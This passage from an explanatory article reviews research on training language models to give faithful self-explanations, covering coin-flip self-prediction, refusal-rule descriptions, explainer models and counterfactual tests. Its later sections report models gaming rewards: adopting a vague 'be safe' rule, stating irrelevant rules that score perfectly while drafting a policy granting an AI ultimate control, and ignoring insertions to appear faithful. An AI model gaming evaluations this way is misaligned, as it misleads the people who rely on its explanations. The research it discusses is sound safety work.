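In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) rewarded agreement between a model's general statements about itself and its behaviour in separate sessions. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, and wrote out 100 flips at a time. The training data included flips for every coin but stated the chance of heads for only half of them.

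When the researchers asked the model to state the chance of heads, they rewarded it according to how well its number q predicted flips that it had written itself. With h heads and t tails, the reward is

$$\phi = h \ln q + t \ln(1 - q)$$

The reward is highest when q equals the observed share of heads. If the model wrote 12 heads and 88 tails, stating 0.12 gives a reward of −36.7 and stating 0.30 gives −45.8. The reward falls gradually as q moves away from the observed share, and a reward for explaining a risk estimate should also be graded.

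The researchers applied this training to 40 coins and held back 10. On those 10, R² between the stated chances and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A comparison model, trained on the true chances for all the other coins, reached 0.62. Ten coins is a small sample, but the result suggests that a model can learn to estimate its own behaviour numerically without being given the right answers. However, the model only had to report one number for each coin, and didn't have to explain it.

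The other experiment was about refusals. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 described in two or three sentences how it handled a type of request, such as requests involving hate speech. Judges based on the same model then scored whether the model's response to an actual request fitted the description. The researchers could train the description to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the description, or both.

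Training the model's descriptions made them much more useful to an outsider. Google's Gemini read them and wrote requests that the model should refuse by its own rules, and the model refused 36% before the training and 92% after. On 400 borderline requests, the normalised simulatability gain, which measures how much the descriptions improve Gemini's predictions, rose from −9% to 81%. Training the model's behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the descriptions then made Gemini's predictions worse, with a gain of −29%.

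A hospital could likewise train its model's estimates to fit its explanations. If the model claimed to rely on heart failure, training could make it do so, and the explanation would become faithful. But if living in a nursing home does predict death, the estimates would become less accurate. Pres and colleagues also warn that behaviour training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. A bank might accept less accurate estimates to stop a model from using an applicant's religion.

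### Whether a model is its own best explainer

Li and colleagues froze one model, the target, and trained another, the explainer, to predict how the target's answers would change. In one task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B as the target.

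| Explainer | Fully correct | F1 for whether the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 |

Untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, though the hint mattered in about half the cases. Training on measured effects greatly improved both explainers, and a copy of the target did much better than Llama.

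The researchers call this advantage privileged access. But a copy of Qwen also has Qwen's knowledge, so it could predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama would answer differently. The copy could therefore succeed without any information about how the hint affected the target model. A better comparison would be a different model that had first been trained to imitate Qwen's answers.

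In another task, explainers described what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Here the explainer received the feature itself as a list of numbers, so it couldn't succeed by answering a question as the target would. A copy of the target scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, and Qwen scored 70. Two close relatives of the target, an earlier Llama and a version trained to follow instructions, both scored 77. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored only 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' internal states. Having internal states like the target's therefore seems to help an explainer, and using the same model is the easiest way to get them. The copy also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35%.

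Freezing the target also solves the problem of outdated measurements. A hospital could leave its risk model untouched and train a copy to explain the estimates. They would stay as well calibrated as before, and the measured influences would stay correct however long the copy trained. The doctor would then be reading an explanation from a trained copy of the model that produced the 0.12, so the hospital would still have to test how well the two models match.

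### When the reward is also the test

A counterfactual test inserts a few pieces of text as a sample of everything that might influence a model. A good score suggests that the model also mentions other influences, but if training rewarded it for mentioning the same kind of insertion, the score is evidence only about that kind. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Llama scored 0.54 on random words after training on random words, but only 0.06 on opinions. Someone who saw only the first score might have trusted the model to disclose the influence of what a patient's family had said.

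Models can also learn to score well in unintended ways. Pres and colleagues found that their model tended to settle on the rule "be safe" for every type of request, which fit nearly anything the model did and so predicted nothing. They countered this with more detailed prompts, extra rewards and judges who held opposing ethical views, reasoning that such judges would disagree about a vague rule.

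The trained model's rules could still leave out the issue a request raised. In one example, a user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects came first. The original model had a rule about not discussing its inner workings, and it wrote the policy. After training on descriptions, it wrote the policy again, but its rule for requests about human control over AI now prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems and descriptions of suicide methods. The judges' score rose from 0 to 1 because the response broke none of these prohibitions. A risk model could similarly write, "The estimate would be far higher if she had arrived in cardiac arrest." That is probably true of every patient on the ward, and it wouldn't lead the doctor to the nursing home.

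Such statements persist when no training case tests them. Pres and colleagues saw this with Qwen3-8B, which complied with so many requests that its rules about refusing went untested. Training on discharge notes would need edits that raise the risk estimate, edits that lower it, and edits that sound important but don't change it.

If training can change the estimates as well as the explanations, a model can also score as perfectly faithful under the binary reward by ignoring every insertion and mentioning none of them. The extreme case is the constant model from the first table, which gives every patient an estimate of 0.12. Developers who don't freeze the estimates should therefore report the AUROC and calibration error along with any gain in faithfulness.

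The best protection is to judge the explanations with a test that played no part in the training. Zhao and Daumé's student test comes close to this, as does the evaluation by Pres and colleagues, who used Gemini as the judge but trained with other judges. Doi and colleagues blacked out words both to choose their training words and to test the explanations, so part of their gain may be specific to blacked-out text. For a model trained on inserted words, a hospital could change whole facts, such as where the patient goes after discharge, and check whether the explanations change accordingly. It should include some facts whose effect on the model would surprise a doctor. The hospital also has to use this test sparingly. If it tries 20 versions of the model and keeps the one with the best result, it has started to train on that test too.
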